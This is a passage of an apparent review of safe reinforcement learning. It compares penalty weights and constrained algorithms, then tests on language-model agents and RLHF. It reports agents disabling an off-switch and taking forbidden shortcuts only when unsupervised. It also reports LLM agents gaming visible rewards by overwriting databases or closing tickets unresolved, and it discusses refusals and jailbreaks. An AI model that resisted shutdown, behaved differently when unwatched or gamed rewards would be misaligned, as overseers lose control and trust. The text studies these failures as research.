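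A sweep with widely spaced weights can instead make a steep but gradual change look like a jump. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents from stored data and varies the largest value that the multiplier can take. In a simulated drone task, the cost was 13.32 times the limit with a maximum of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a maximum of 5, and zero with a maximum of 10. The usable range may begin anywhere between 2 and 5. In the same experiments, 5 was a good choice across tasks, while larger values sometimes lowered the reward where costs were already low.

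A penalty can produce a useful policy between ignoring danger and doing nothing only if the agent can reduce harm without giving up the task, and if the penalty is lower when it does. Precipice Plunge meets both conditions, so its sharp switch leads to a good policy instead of an inactive one. The SafeLife exit task has a safer route, but the agents did not learn to prefer it at any weight. In Remedy Rush at a weight of 2, a good policy existed and earned more reward than doing nothing, but PPO did not find it. A finer sweep might find a better weight for Remedy Rush. For the exit task, changing the measure of side effects looks more promising than trying more weights.

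## Comparisons of actor-critic algorithms

Besides sweeping the penalty for a single algorithm, researchers have compared different algorithms on the same task. In these tests, one agent may run through a hazard, another may avoid it by doing nothing, and a third may repeatedly go over and under its cost budget.

### A2C and Rainbow in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compared A2C with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that picks actions by their estimated values and has no separate actor. The tasks use grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, where an agent typically gains 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Each task also has a hidden score for what the designer really wants. In the first five tasks below, the reward and the hidden score disagree, so even an agent that optimised the reward perfectly would behave badly. In the last three, they agree.

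| Task | A2C | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Disables the switch | Leaves the switch alone |
| Absent supervisor | Takes a forbidden short cut when unsupervised | Same |
| Side effects | Pushes a box where it may get stuck | Same |
| Boat race | Goes back and forth over one rewarded cell | Same |
| Tomato watering | Hides the dry plants from its own view | Same |
| Island navigation | Reaches the goal after more than 100 falls into water | Same |
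| Lava, with the bridge moved after training | Average return −78.5 | Average return −72.5 |
| Friend or foe | Nearly optimal in all three rooms | Weak in the hostile room |

In the absent-supervisor task, the short cut carries a fixed penalty of 30 only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut whenever the supervisor was absent, a failure that is optimal under the reward. If the agent could not see the supervisor, the penalty would average 15 per use, enough to deter any short cut that saves fewer than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections.

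A2C and Rainbow differed most clearly on the off-switch task. On its way to the goal, the robot passes a cell where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the interruption, and pressing it gives the highest expected reward. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, because it records the action the robot carried out, which during an interruption isn't the one it chose. Interruptions therefore don't lower its estimate of the value of walking on towards the goal, so the button seems to bring no benefit. Rainbow's failure to press the button is a learning failure under the reward as written, though the designer would welcome it.

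The same problem also hurt Rainbow in a task that did not include A2C. Drinking a flask of whisky gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes 90% of its later moves random. Ordinary Rainbow drank it because it estimates future rewards as if it will act well afterwards. Rainbow learned to walk around the flask when the on-policy SARSA update replaced Q-learning.

In the lava task, some agents ignored the danger and ran straight into the lava, while others were effectively inactive, pushing against the same wall for the whole episode. The average returns don't show how many agents did each. In the friend-or-foe task, the best policy for the hostile room is to choose between two boxes at random. A2C's actor learned this policy, but Rainbow walked into a wall until an exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. Rainbow's approach stopped working once exploration had fallen to 1%. An algorithm that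 can randomize only through exploration would also do poorly under a cost budget that requires a mixed policy.

Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. They also adjusted A2C's entropy setting from task to task, but used nearly the same settings for Rainbow throughout. The results therefore describe A2C when its training goes well and provide little information about how often it goes badly.

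### Over budget, inactive or useful

Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to the Safety Gym robot tasks. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained PPO and eight constrained algorithms on 26 single-agent tasks, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. They report reward as a share of plain PPO's reward, and cost as a multiple of the limit.

The constrained algorithms that matter most here are PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and CPO. The first two adjust an ordinary multiplier, and CPPO-PID adds the PID terms. At each update, CPO looks for the best nearby policy that meets the budget, and if there is none, it changes the policy only to reduce cost. It doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

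The table sorts their final results on the 20 navigation tasks, where plain PPO always exceeded the budget. "Almost no reward" means less than a tenth of PPO's reward.

| Algorithm | Over budget | Within budget, almost no reward | Within budget, more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| CPPO-PID | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| CPO | 12 | 1 | 7 |

The two ordinary Lagrangian versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, found an acceptable policy equally often, but they failed differently. PPO-Lagrangian was as likely to be inactive as over budget, while all 12 of TRPO-Lagrangian's failures were over budget, three of them by less than 10%.

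A policy can also exceed its cost budget without ignoring the hazard. In the task where a car earns reward for driving in a circle, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.8 times the budget, compared with 8.4 times for plain PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian had clearly responded to the cost, though not enough to meet the budget.

Some agents were unsafe and also performed their tasks poorly. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, CPO caused nearly as much cost as PPO (4.0 and 4.4 times the budget) but earned 12% of PPO's reward. CPPO-PID caused more cost than PPO on three tasks, and on one of them, where a car drives to a goal, it earned 3% of PPO's reward. These policies are probably learning failures, since a robot that stayed still in a safe place would do about as well on the task and cause less cost.

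Final averages cannot show whether an algorithm's cost oscillated, so Ji and colleagues looked at how far the cost strayed from the budget during training. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was often far above or far below the budget, while CPO's stayed closer. CPPO-PID spent less time far above the budget than PPO-Lagrangian did, which fits PID control's purpose of damping oscillations. But damping does not guarantee that the cost settles within budget, since CPPO-PID finished over budget on 11 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian.

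The algorithms were much more alike on six tasks where a robot runs under a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO on these tasks. Speeding has an immediate cost and slowing down avoids it, so the agent gets frequent, clear feedback. The navigation tasks are more random.

Unconstrained PPO's reward is an imperfect baseline for judging constrained agents. RCPO, another multiplier method, stayed within budget and earned 5.3 times as much reward as unconstrained PPO on a task where a simple robot called Point had to push a box. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so PPO must have missed a far better policy. A constrained agent that matched PPO on this task would have seemed to perform very well while earning less than a fifth of RCPO's reward.

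### One name, three outcomes

Ji and colleagues also compared their code with older implementations of the same algorithms. The results below are for TRPO-Lagrangian on a humanoid robot with a speed limit.

| Implementation | Reward, as a share of PPO's | Cost, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO, by Ji and colleagues | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| Safety Starter Agents, by OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.01 |
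| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The three versions have the same algorithm name and budget, but the first breaks the limit, the second barely does the task and the third does what the designer wants. PPO-Lagrangian's results also varied in a navigation task, where its cost was 1.5 times the budget in SafePO and 0.77 times the budget in OpenAI's code. Differences in network size, learning rates or the speed of the multiplier could explain this variation.

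Numbers like these come from few training runs, often between three and ten per algorithm. If one run in five produces a policy that ignores hazards, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that five runs will produce no such policy, and an 11% chance that ten runs will produce none. Small differences in the counts above, such as 12 tasks against 11, therefore mean very little.

### PPO and TRPO under the same safety method

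To isolate the effect of the base algorithm, researchers need to keep the safety method fixed. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this on the six Doom tasks in *HASARD*. They combined PPO and TRPO with an ordinary multiplier and with a PID multiplier, and trained all four combinations on the easiest level. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | PPO, ordinary | TRPO, ordinary | PPO, PID | TRPO, PID |
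|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 / 52.41 | 4.06 / 48.61 | 8.99 / 49.79 | 0.36 / 8.18 |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 / 52.00 | 30.48 / 49.91 | 45.23 / 50.53 | 23.81 / 50.93 |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37 / 5.25 | 21.69 / 4.98 | 38.19 / 4.90 | 10.36 / 4.54 |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09 / 5.61 | 31.63 / 7.28 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 34.74 / 10.13 |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 / 44.96 | 177.93 / 309.16 | 231.53 / 43.91 | 172.87 / 299.46 |
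| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 / 5.62 | 16.84 / 6.85 | 26.51 / 5.25 | 12.81 / 6.84 |

Most of the costs are near 50 in three tasks and near 5 in the other three, so the budgets are presumably about 50 and 5. Tomilin and colleagues write that the TRPO versions meet the safety threshold, but in Precipice Plunge the costs of those versions are about six times the apparent budget.

Plain TRPO leaps to the bottom of the cave for a reward of 243 and a cost of 469. The averages for TRPO with PID could come from a mixture of runs. If three of its five runs leapt in the same way, the other two must have averaged a reward of about 67 and a cost of about 45, just inside the apparent budget. Only the results of the separate runs could confirm this. Either way, the result is a learning failure, since PPO with PID earned more reward in the same task at a seventh of the cost.

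TRPO with PID failed in the opposite direction in Armament Burden, where it earned a reward of 0.36 and used only about a sixth of the apparent budget. The multiplier should have fallen with so little of the budget used, but the agent earns a reward only when it carries a weapon back to the delivery zone, so once it stops making deliveries it gets little feedback to start again. TRPO was able to learn the task without a constraint, earning 7.24.

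The base algorithm also affected which safety method looked better. In Armament Burden, PID raised PPO's reward from 7.51 to 8.99 but cut TRPO's from 4.06 to 0.36. A benchmark with a single base algorithm would not show this difference. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares safety methods fairly by giving them all the same TRPO base and network size, but a method that comes last on TRPO might do well on PPO.

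The comparison in Doom may also be unfair to TRPO. All the agents shared settings that came largely from an existing PPO setup for Doom, and even without constraints, TRPO earned less reward than PPO in five of the six tasks. Some of the gap between the constrained versions probably comes from this difference between the underlying algorithms.

### Missed policies in Doom

Changing the safety method while keeping PPO can also replace one failure with the other. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO with the Sauté method, which lets the agent observe its remaining budget. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, PPO with Sauté had a cost of 424, close to plain PPO's 476. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, it earned a reward of 1.17, while PPO with PID earned 13.51 at a cost of 5.14.

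The leap may be difficult for Sauté to handle because all the damage occurs on landing. By then the agent has collected its reward for depth, and the episode may end before the later penalties outweigh that reward.

The cautious agents may have given up more reward than safety required. Tomilin and colleagues had a person play the same tasks. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, the player averaged a reward of 36.91 with a safety cost of 4.22, far better than any of the algorithms that kept their cost low. The level goes dark from time to time, and none of the agents learned to fetch the night-vision goggles first. The comparison is rough because the player had a larger set of actions and played only ten episodes per task.

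A second test used the same algorithm, budget and number of training steps. Trained only on the hardest level, PPO with PID earned a reward of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89. When it spent a third of its training on each level, from easiest to hardest, it earned 18.82 at a cost of 4.90. The low reward after direct training was therefore a learning failure, because a better policy was available.

Results also depend on when training stops. On the easiest level of Remedy Rush, maps of the agent's movements show that PPO with PID first wandered at random, then collected items recklessly, then hardly moved, and finally collected items with care. Someone who stopped training early could have reported either of two failures, recklessness or inactivity.

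### Short, risky routes

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared four versions of TRPO in PointGoal1-Hard, a modified Safety Gym task in which a simple robot earns reward for moving towards and reaching a goal. Touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. The four versions were plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and TRPO-Minmax, which replaces the −1 with the automatically estimated penalty described earlier. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the two constrained versions, had a budget of zero. The researchers trained each version ten times.

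Plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all ended up driving fairly directly towards the goal, with high returns, short episodes and a high rate of collisions. TRPO-Minmax took longer routes and collided far less often. Its returns were lower, but it still learned to reach the goal.

Plain TRPO's result may be an optimum failure, since a penalty of 1 could well be below break-even. This does not explain the other two results, because a policy that often collides cannot satisfy a budget of zero. Those two algorithms failed to meet their own constraint, although TRPO-Minmax shows that the same base algorithm could learn much safer behaviour.

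The comparison lacks a control that runs plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty. TRPO-Minmax differs from plain TRPO in both the size of its penalty and how it sets it. If a fixed penalty of 10 worked as well, the automatic estimate would still save the designer some tuning, but it would not be a better way to learn.

Sootla and colleagues compared a Sauté version of TRPO with the same three baselines in another Safety Gym task. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO lowered the average cost, but many episodes still went over the budget, and costs varied as much as with plain TRPO. Sauté TRPO went over the budget in only a few episodes. It earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian in most episodes, but in a few it gave up much of its task performance for safety.

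The choice of budget explains much of this. Sootla and colleagues set it to the average cost of plain TRPO, so an agent that ignored the cost would roughly satisfy a constraint on the average. A multiplier is barely needed under such a budget, so the test can't measure how well TRPO-Lagrangian handles a limit that is hard to meet.

### When the budget is zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested ten constrained algorithms, with five training runs each, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They set the budget to zero, the strictest possible limit, and measured the share of episodes without any violation and the *safe reward*, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero.

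Four of the tasks, in which a robot drives to a goal or pushes a box among many hazards, were difficult. The table sorts the ten algorithms by their final results.

| Task | Violations in more than half of episodes | Safer, but safe reward below zero | Safer, with some safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Car, goal | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Point robot, push | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Car, push | 1 | 7 | 2 |

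Of the 40 combinations, 7 ended up unsafe and 25 became safer but earned no useful reward. The remaining 8 are not impressive either, as none avoided violations in more than 79% of episodes. The only success in the first row is TRPO-Lagrangian, with a safe reward of 0.09.

In both goal tasks, the unsafe algorithms were PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and FOCOPS. With the point robot, CUP earned three times as much raw reward as any algorithm outside this group, but completed only 15% of its episodes without a violation. It may have been ignoring the hazards, but we cannot confirm this because the comparison does not include an agent trained without a constraint.

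In the goal tasks, the robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal, so a robot that stood still would score about zero. CPO's safe reward with the point robot was −1.3, which suggests that the robot moved away from the goal, and 14% of its episodes still contained a violation. If the robot starts clear of hazards, standing still would have earned more reward and avoided the violations.

Averages can mislead here as well. On a one-legged robot with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian completed 58% of episodes safely, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across runs. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 49 points, so some runs must have been almost always safe and others almost never, and perhaps no agent was safe 58% of the time.

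### Why a zero budget stalls learning

With a budget of zero, the cost can never be under budget, so an ordinary multiplier can rise but never fall. This prevents the usual oscillation, but it also removes the correction that would make an overcautious agent more active. The outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value and growth rate.

CPO has a different problem, which is that it can keep a robot from learning to use a safe route. Suppose the way to the goal leads through a room where turning left is safe and turning right is not. An untrained robot turns at random, so entering the room causes harm. No nearby policy has zero cost, so CPO reduces cost as fast as it can, which involves entering the room less often. In a small example with this structure, Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO never makes the robot enter more often than it did at the start. If the robot began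 by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best return, even though always turning left would be safe.

Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, asks for less at each step. Let $J_C(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the current policy and $c_k^*$ the lowest cost that any nearby policy can reach. The next policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\left[J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\right]$$

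and may use whatever freedom is left to raise the reward. With $\beta = 1$, this is CPO. Suppose the current cost is 0.20 and the lowest cost within reach is 0.16. CPO must go all the way to 0.16, but with $\beta = 0.75$ a cost of 0.17 is enough. The robot can use the slack to learn the left turn while it keeps entering the room. In a finite environment, an idealised version of this rule converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost.

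SB-TRPO earned a positive safe reward in all four difficult tasks and completed between 66% and 79% of its episodes without a violation. This made it the most consistent of the algorithms, but a robot that breaks a strict rule in at least one episode out of five is hardly safe. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards for real use.

The main version of SB-TRPO has no critic and estimates advantages from full returns. A version with a critic was less safe and earned more reward at the same $\beta$, but raising $\beta$ to 0.8 made the two about equal. In these tasks, demanding safety at each update seems to have mattered more than the critic.

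The baselines may have been at a disadvantage because they ran with SafePO's default settings and a budget of 0, whereas Safety-Gymnasium normally uses a budget of 25. With a budget of 25, CPO had earned 78% of PPO's reward in the easier version of the point robot's goal task and exceeded the cost limit by 10%. But when Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15, the baselines became less safe, and their rewards rose only modestly on the harder tasks.

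Tomilin and colleagues tested strict limits in Doom, under which a violation usually ended the episode or erased most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. In Remedy Rush, its reward fell from 36.37 under the ordinary budget to 0.01. In the sixth task, Precipice Plunge, it learned to take the stairs and earned 194.4.

PPO with a fixed penalty did much worse in Precipice Plunge. The agent leapt, earning a reward of 37 and incurring a cost of 10 when the fall ended the episode. If the penalty weight was 1, as in the main experiments, leaping returned 27, while taking the stairs would have returned about 194, roughly seven times as much. As in the penalty sweep, leaping was still better than standing at the top.

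### Off-policy algorithms

Apart from Rainbow, all the agents compared so far learned on-policy. Sootla and colleagues included SAC in one experiment, in which a pendulum has to swing upright while spending little time near an unsafe angle. They trained Lagrangian and Sauté versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO, as well as CPO.

All three Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded the budget in some episodes, but none of the Sauté versions did. In this task, the safety method mattered more than whether the base algorithm was on-policy. SAC with Sauté had the best overall results. But a pendulum has only a few state variables, so its critic has far less to learn than one that must detect hazards from a robot's sensors.

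Sootla and colleagues used only TRPO and its relatives in their later model-free experiments. One reason was that switching from the Lagrangian version to the Sauté version reduced performance less for TRPO than for SAC or PPO. This is a reasonable way to present a new method, but it means that they tested Sauté on the harder tasks with the base algorithm that suited it best.

On harder tasks, both Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that the off-policy cost critic in extensions of SAC underestimated cost. The PPO and TRPO versions in the benchmarks learn from fresh experience, so we cannot use them to judge how often this happens off-policy. Dalal and colleagues tested DDPG, but without a multiplier.

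A fair ranking of DDPG, TD3 and SAC would require training all three with the same multiplier, budget and type of cost critic, as Tomilin and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO. Researchers should also record the critics' predicted costs alongside the measured ones. If an agent exceeds its budget while its critic predicts a low cost, it needs a better critic. If the critic predicts the excess correctly, the multiplier is the more likely cause.

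## Tests on language-model agents

The agents in earlier sections started training with no information about lava or water. A language model has already been trained on text about both, so it might avoid them without any penalty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this on text versions of the gridworlds from the previous section.

### Recognising danger without training

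The first tests involved no training and covered four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but not the reward or the aim.

On the island, all four models scored close to the maximum, so they almost always reached the goal without entering the water. Scores were much lower on the lava task, where GPT-5-mini averaged −34. In one failed episode, it identified the lava and planned a way around it, but lost track of which column it was in and turned into the lava too early.

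Safe behaviour could also be accidental. In the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked straight onto it.

In the absent-supervisor task, the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The prompt never mentioned a reward, so the models can't have weighed the penalty against the shorter route, although Çağatan and Zhao treat this behavior as gaming the reward. Missing information explains some of the failures. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

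### Training on the visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares their returns. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO updates the policy much as PPO does but has no critic, so the critic errors described earlier can't occur. Normalisation can still hide rare harm, though. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.02 and a penalty of 200, the short route had an average normalised advantage of +0.56 in batches of 50 trips. Çağatan and Zhao used groups of four. In groups of that size, with two long and two short trips, the average rises to about +0.94.

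The models trained only on the visible reward. The table shows how both scores changed for the two larger models. The scores after training are approximate, and the 14B runs stopped before they fully converged.

| Task | Model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 7B | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14B | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat race | 7B | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
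| Boat race | 14B | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

(The first row describes two of the three 7B runs. The other stalled.)

The hidden score rose in every row, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve hidden performance. It rose less than the visible score, leaving a gap between the two that the untrained models did not have.

In the absent-supervisor task, the gap is about 15 for both models. The supervisor is absent in half of the episodes, and in those only the hidden score subtracts the penalty of 30 for taking the short cut. A gap of 15 therefore means that the models took the short cut in nearly every unsupervised episode. An agent that always took the short cut could have a hidden score of at most 20, because reaching the goal is worth 50 and the penalty is 30. The 14B model scored 25, so it must usually have taken the long route when the supervisor was present. That is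 close to the best possible policy for the visible reward, which makes it an optimum failure. The 7B model's scores are consistent with always taking the short cut. When the supervisor is present, that policy takes a visible penalty of 30 to save a few steps, so it is also a learning failure.

In the boat race, the models moved back and forth over one rewarded cell. Entering an arrow cell in the right direction earns 3 points and every step subtracts 1, so each two-step loop earns 1. A full lap takes eight steps, crosses four arrows and earns 4. Both strategies average 0.5 points per step, or 25 over a 50-step episode, so the visible reward does not favor laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training, had a visible score of 24 and a hidden score of 48.

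Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying the models settle on a rewarding habit before they find the safe policy. They tried finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history of past moves and an entropy bonus. None of these helped in the absent-supervisor task, and a small entropy bonus didn't help in the boat race either. A larger bonus made the models' output incoherent. But a model that had tried every route would still earn more by taking the shortcut when unsupervised.

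Exploration does matter on the island. The smaller models treated water as the goal, perhaps because entering either one ends the episode. Entering the water seems to carry no penalty of its own, since the untrained 14B model averaged −2.1, roughly the penalty for two steps. Wandering for 50 steps returns −50, so GRPO reinforced entering the water early. This was a learning failure, since reaching the goal returns about 45. One 14B run did find the goal.

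In the lava task, the hazard carries a penalty of about 50, which makes a quick death slightly worse than wandering. Models of all four sizes learned that task. The lava and water maps also differ in other ways, and adding the same penalty to the water would show whether the penalty explains the result.

### Reflecting on reward without training

A language model can also change its behaviour by rewriting its own instructions. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash three rounds of three episodes on each gridworld. After each round, the model read its actions and the reward it had earned, then wrote new instructions for the next round. The model's weights never change, so the method relies on reflection on reward rather than gradient training.

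In one version, the model also received a one-bit warning at each step that was dangerous according to the hidden score. The warning didn't indicate why the step was dangerous or how dangerous it was. In the reward-only version, the model saw only the visible reward.

With reward alone, the boat race agent running on Claude fell from 20, the best hidden score, to 0 and then to −10, the worst, in two rounds of rewriting its instructions. With warnings, it ended at 20 in all three runs. It also stayed at 20 when its instructions never changed, so rewriting them with reward alone caused the drop and the warnings prevented it. The reward-only runs varied a good deal, with a median final score of −10 but at least one of the three ending at 20.

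The decline, which Gallego describes as reward hacking, looks more like a learning failure because the visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 to −5. The prompts may have contributed, since the general template includes an instruction to find a route to a goal marked G, and the boat race board has no such cell. The reward-only agent also read "No safety warnings" after every episode, even dangerous ones. A fairer control would leave that line out.

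The other tasks show a clearer pattern. Three of those in the table are office versions of the gridworlds, in which an agent can overwrite a database, close support tickets without resolving them, or skim documents it should review. The last two columns give Claude's median final hidden scores.

| Task | Visible reward, safe course | Visible reward, unsafe course | Hidden score, reward only | Hidden score, with warnings |
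|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 | 45 | 35 | 43 |
| Database | 46 | 48 | 38 | 46 |
| Support tickets | 10 | 30 | −1 | 10 |
| Document review | 39 | 27 | 39 | 39 |
| Whisky | 44 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Boat race | 10 | −5 | −10 | 20 |

Reflecting on reward was enough for the agent to take the safe course when the visible reward favoured it, except in the boat race. The agent needed the warnings if the visible reward favoured the unsafe course.

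Those warnings were unusually good because the program computed them from the hidden score. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, the average hidden score fell by 15%. In the absent-supervisor task, the score fell from 41 to 17.

### Missing penalties

In the first three rows, the penalty is missing rather than too small. The visible reward subtracts nothing for the data that the database agent destroys or the tickets it leaves unresolved. The absent-supervisor task has a penalty, but doubling it to 60 would not change the best policy when nobody is watching. These are all optimum failures, and the remedy is to penalise the right event, not to increase an existing weight.

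Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a safety penalty when training a counselling chatbot. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, they used a form of DQN to learn which counselling strategy to choose, then trained a language model on the results. One part of the reward penalised any strategy other than a safety measure when the person was at high risk, for example of suicide. Without that part, the share of high-risk cases that the model missed rose from 31% to 64%, while its rating for strategy effectiveness rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.71 out of 5. The study only compared training with and without the penalty, so we can't tell how large the penalty had to be.

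### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Studies of training from human feedback vary the weight given to safety. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to make a weapon is harmless but doesn't help the person asking.

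*Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. It then used PPO with a multiplier on the cost. Over three rounds, harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop was not due to the multiplier alone, because the later rounds also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

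The same work compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4.

This does not prove that a fixed weight is worse in principle. Training from human feedback usually also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Like SAC's entropy bonus, this penalty makes the best policy change gradually as the weight changes. In theory, the right fixed weight then leads to the same policy as the multiplier. The multiplier's advantage is that it searches for that weight. A fairer test would train a new model with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value.

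Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed weight $\lambda$ but applied it only to cost above the limit:

$$J_R - \lambda\,\max(0,\ J_C - d)$$

This is the exact penalty from an earlier section. The paper proves that the excess cost stays below $\epsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the expected reward is never negative. If it can be negative, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

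They also replaced the cost model after finding that it reacted to alarming words in harmless answers. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and had people judge the models' answers.

| Cost model | Weight | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Original | Fixed, above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
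| New | Fixed, above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed weight did better with either cost model, the opposite of the earlier result. But its size may matter more than its being fixed. In a separate test, weights that varied between 3 and 10 left about half the answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, above the cost limit. A fixed weight of 30 brought every answer below the limit but made many safe answers much less helpful. A varying weight that could reach 30 might have done the same.

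The closest counterpart to an inactive policy is a model that refuses harmless requests. Pandit and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human judges found that the model trained with the original method correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. The model trained with the new cost model and a fixed weight correctly answered 225 and correctly refused 191. The safer model did not refuse more harmless requests, at least at the weight used for this test. For the weight of 30, Pandit and colleagues report lower helpfulness scores but no count of refusals.

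### Safety weights under GRPO

GRPO makes the penalty weight harder to choose because it normalises the returns. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the usual method, which combines reward and penalty before normalising, distorts the weight. Suppose that half of 16 attempts succeed and one breaks a safety rule. Success then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the violation one of 0.24, so with equal weights the safety rule has only about half as much influence as the task. Changing the rule's weight also changes the standard deviation that divides the combined return, which changes the influence of every other term.

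Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and cost separately before combining them. In a lava grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, this kept the models closer to their limits without reducing task performance. However, normalisation discards the units of harm. Multiplying the cost of every violation by ten leaves the normalised costs unchanged, so a designer can no longer use a break-even calculation to set the weight.

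*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same method for a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In one task, it compared three starting values for the multiplier:

| Starting weight | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and in so short a run an adaptive weight behaves much like a fixed one. The designer still has to choose its starting value well, even though adaptation should make that value unimportant. With *SafeDojo*'s settings, the weight can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so it takes at least 40 updates to get from 0.6 to 0.2. In a separate test that started the weight at 0.3, turning off the adjustment raised task completion from 60% to 68% and lowered collision-free completion from 48% to 46%.
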